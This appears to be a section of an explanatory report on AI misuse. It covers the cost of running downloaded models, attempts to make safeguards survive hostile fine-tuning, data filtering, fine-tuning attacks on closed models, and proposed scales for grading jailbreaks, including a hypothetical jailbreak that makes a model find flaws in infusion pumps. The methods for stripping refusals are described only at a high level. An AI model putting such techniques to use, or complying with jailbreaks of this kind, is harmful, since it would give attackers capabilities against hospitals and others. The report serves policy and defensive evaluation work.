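Size is still an obstacle to someone who wants to run a downloaded model. At 4 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 500 gigabytes, so its weights need at least seven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Renting seven chips would cost $21 an hour at an illustrative price of $3 per chip. An ordinary home computer can't run such a model, but a small criminal group could afford to rent the chips. Attackers who don't want to run the model themselves can buy access from a company that hosts it, though the company may add its own filter.

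### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

Anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model until it stops refusing. Developers have tried to prevent this by training the model so that its safeguards resist later changes, or by keeping it from ever learning the dangerous material.

The first approach has a poor record. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues reported a training method whose safeguards withstood thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Later that year, Qi and colleagues gave the attacker more freedom, as a real attacker would have, and found that small changes to the attacker's training set-up could defeat this method and another like it.

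Leaving material out of the training data has worked better, at least for specialist knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the data they used to train models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as earlier methods withstood, and the filtering did not reduce their performance on unrelated tasks. But the models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt.

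The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) identifies the same limit in all such methods. An attacker can get around them by putting the knowledge back, through fine-tuning or while the model is running. This takes some skill, because the attacker has to find the right material first, but an agent that can search the web may find it without help.

Filtering would probably work less well against hacking than against recipes for pathogens. Hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming, which developers don't want to remove, while a pathogen recipe depends more on facts that appear in relatively few documents.

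Retraining threatens some closed models too, because their providers sell it as a service. *Illusory Safety* (2025) describes tests of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let customers fine-tune. The providers restricted the data customers could use, but all three models were still vulnerable in the tests, as was an open-weight DeepSeek model.

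### Grading a jailbreak

A success rate of 98% doesn't measure how much harm a jailbreak can do. The answers may be no more useful than a textbook, or they may help an attacker far more than any existing tool. In mid-2026, Anthropic complained that the industry had no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks, and Quartz (2026) reported that the company was working on one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

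*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a system for rating jailbreaks by the capability an attacker gains, the scope of the jailbreak, and how easily someone can use it. Ferreira compares the system to CVSS, the standard scale for rating ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10.

Anthropic had already published a draft severity scale for hacking jailbreaks that uses similar criteria and adds a fourth, how easily an attacker can discover the jailbreak. Its levels run from 0 to 4, each several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers add up the scores on the four criteria to get the level. They may then raise it, for example if nobody can fix the problem soon, but not lower it. If the jailbreak gives an attacker no new capability, the level is 0 whatever the other scores.

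Anthropic illustrates that rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before then would have been serious, but the same answer would rate 0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

A hypothetical case illustrates the Forum's criteria. Suppose someone discovers a prompt that makes a closed model search for flaws in hospital infusion pumps, which its safeguards should prevent, and the model finds 20. The prompt is narrow in scope because it works only for this kind of device, but it is very easy to use because anyone can paste it in. If free tools already find 18 of the 20 flaws, the attacker gains little and the jailbreak deserves a low grade. If they find none, the attacker gains a lot and the grade should be much higher, even though the model's answers are identical.

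The DeepSeek results would rate high for scope and ease of use, because a fifteen-minute jailbreak worked in every field. Struppek and colleagues found that the answers were detailed and capable, but grading the first criterion, the attacker's gain, would require comparing those answers with what an attacker could get elsewhere.

Because of that comparison, a jailbreak's level can fall while the danger rises. Suppose a company releases an open-weight model that finds all 20 flaws in the pumps without a jailbreak. The closed model's jailbreak now gives an attacker nothing new, so its level falls to 0 under Anthropic's rule. This is sensible for a provider deciding what to fix first, but the hospitals are in more danger than before because anyone can now find the flaws.
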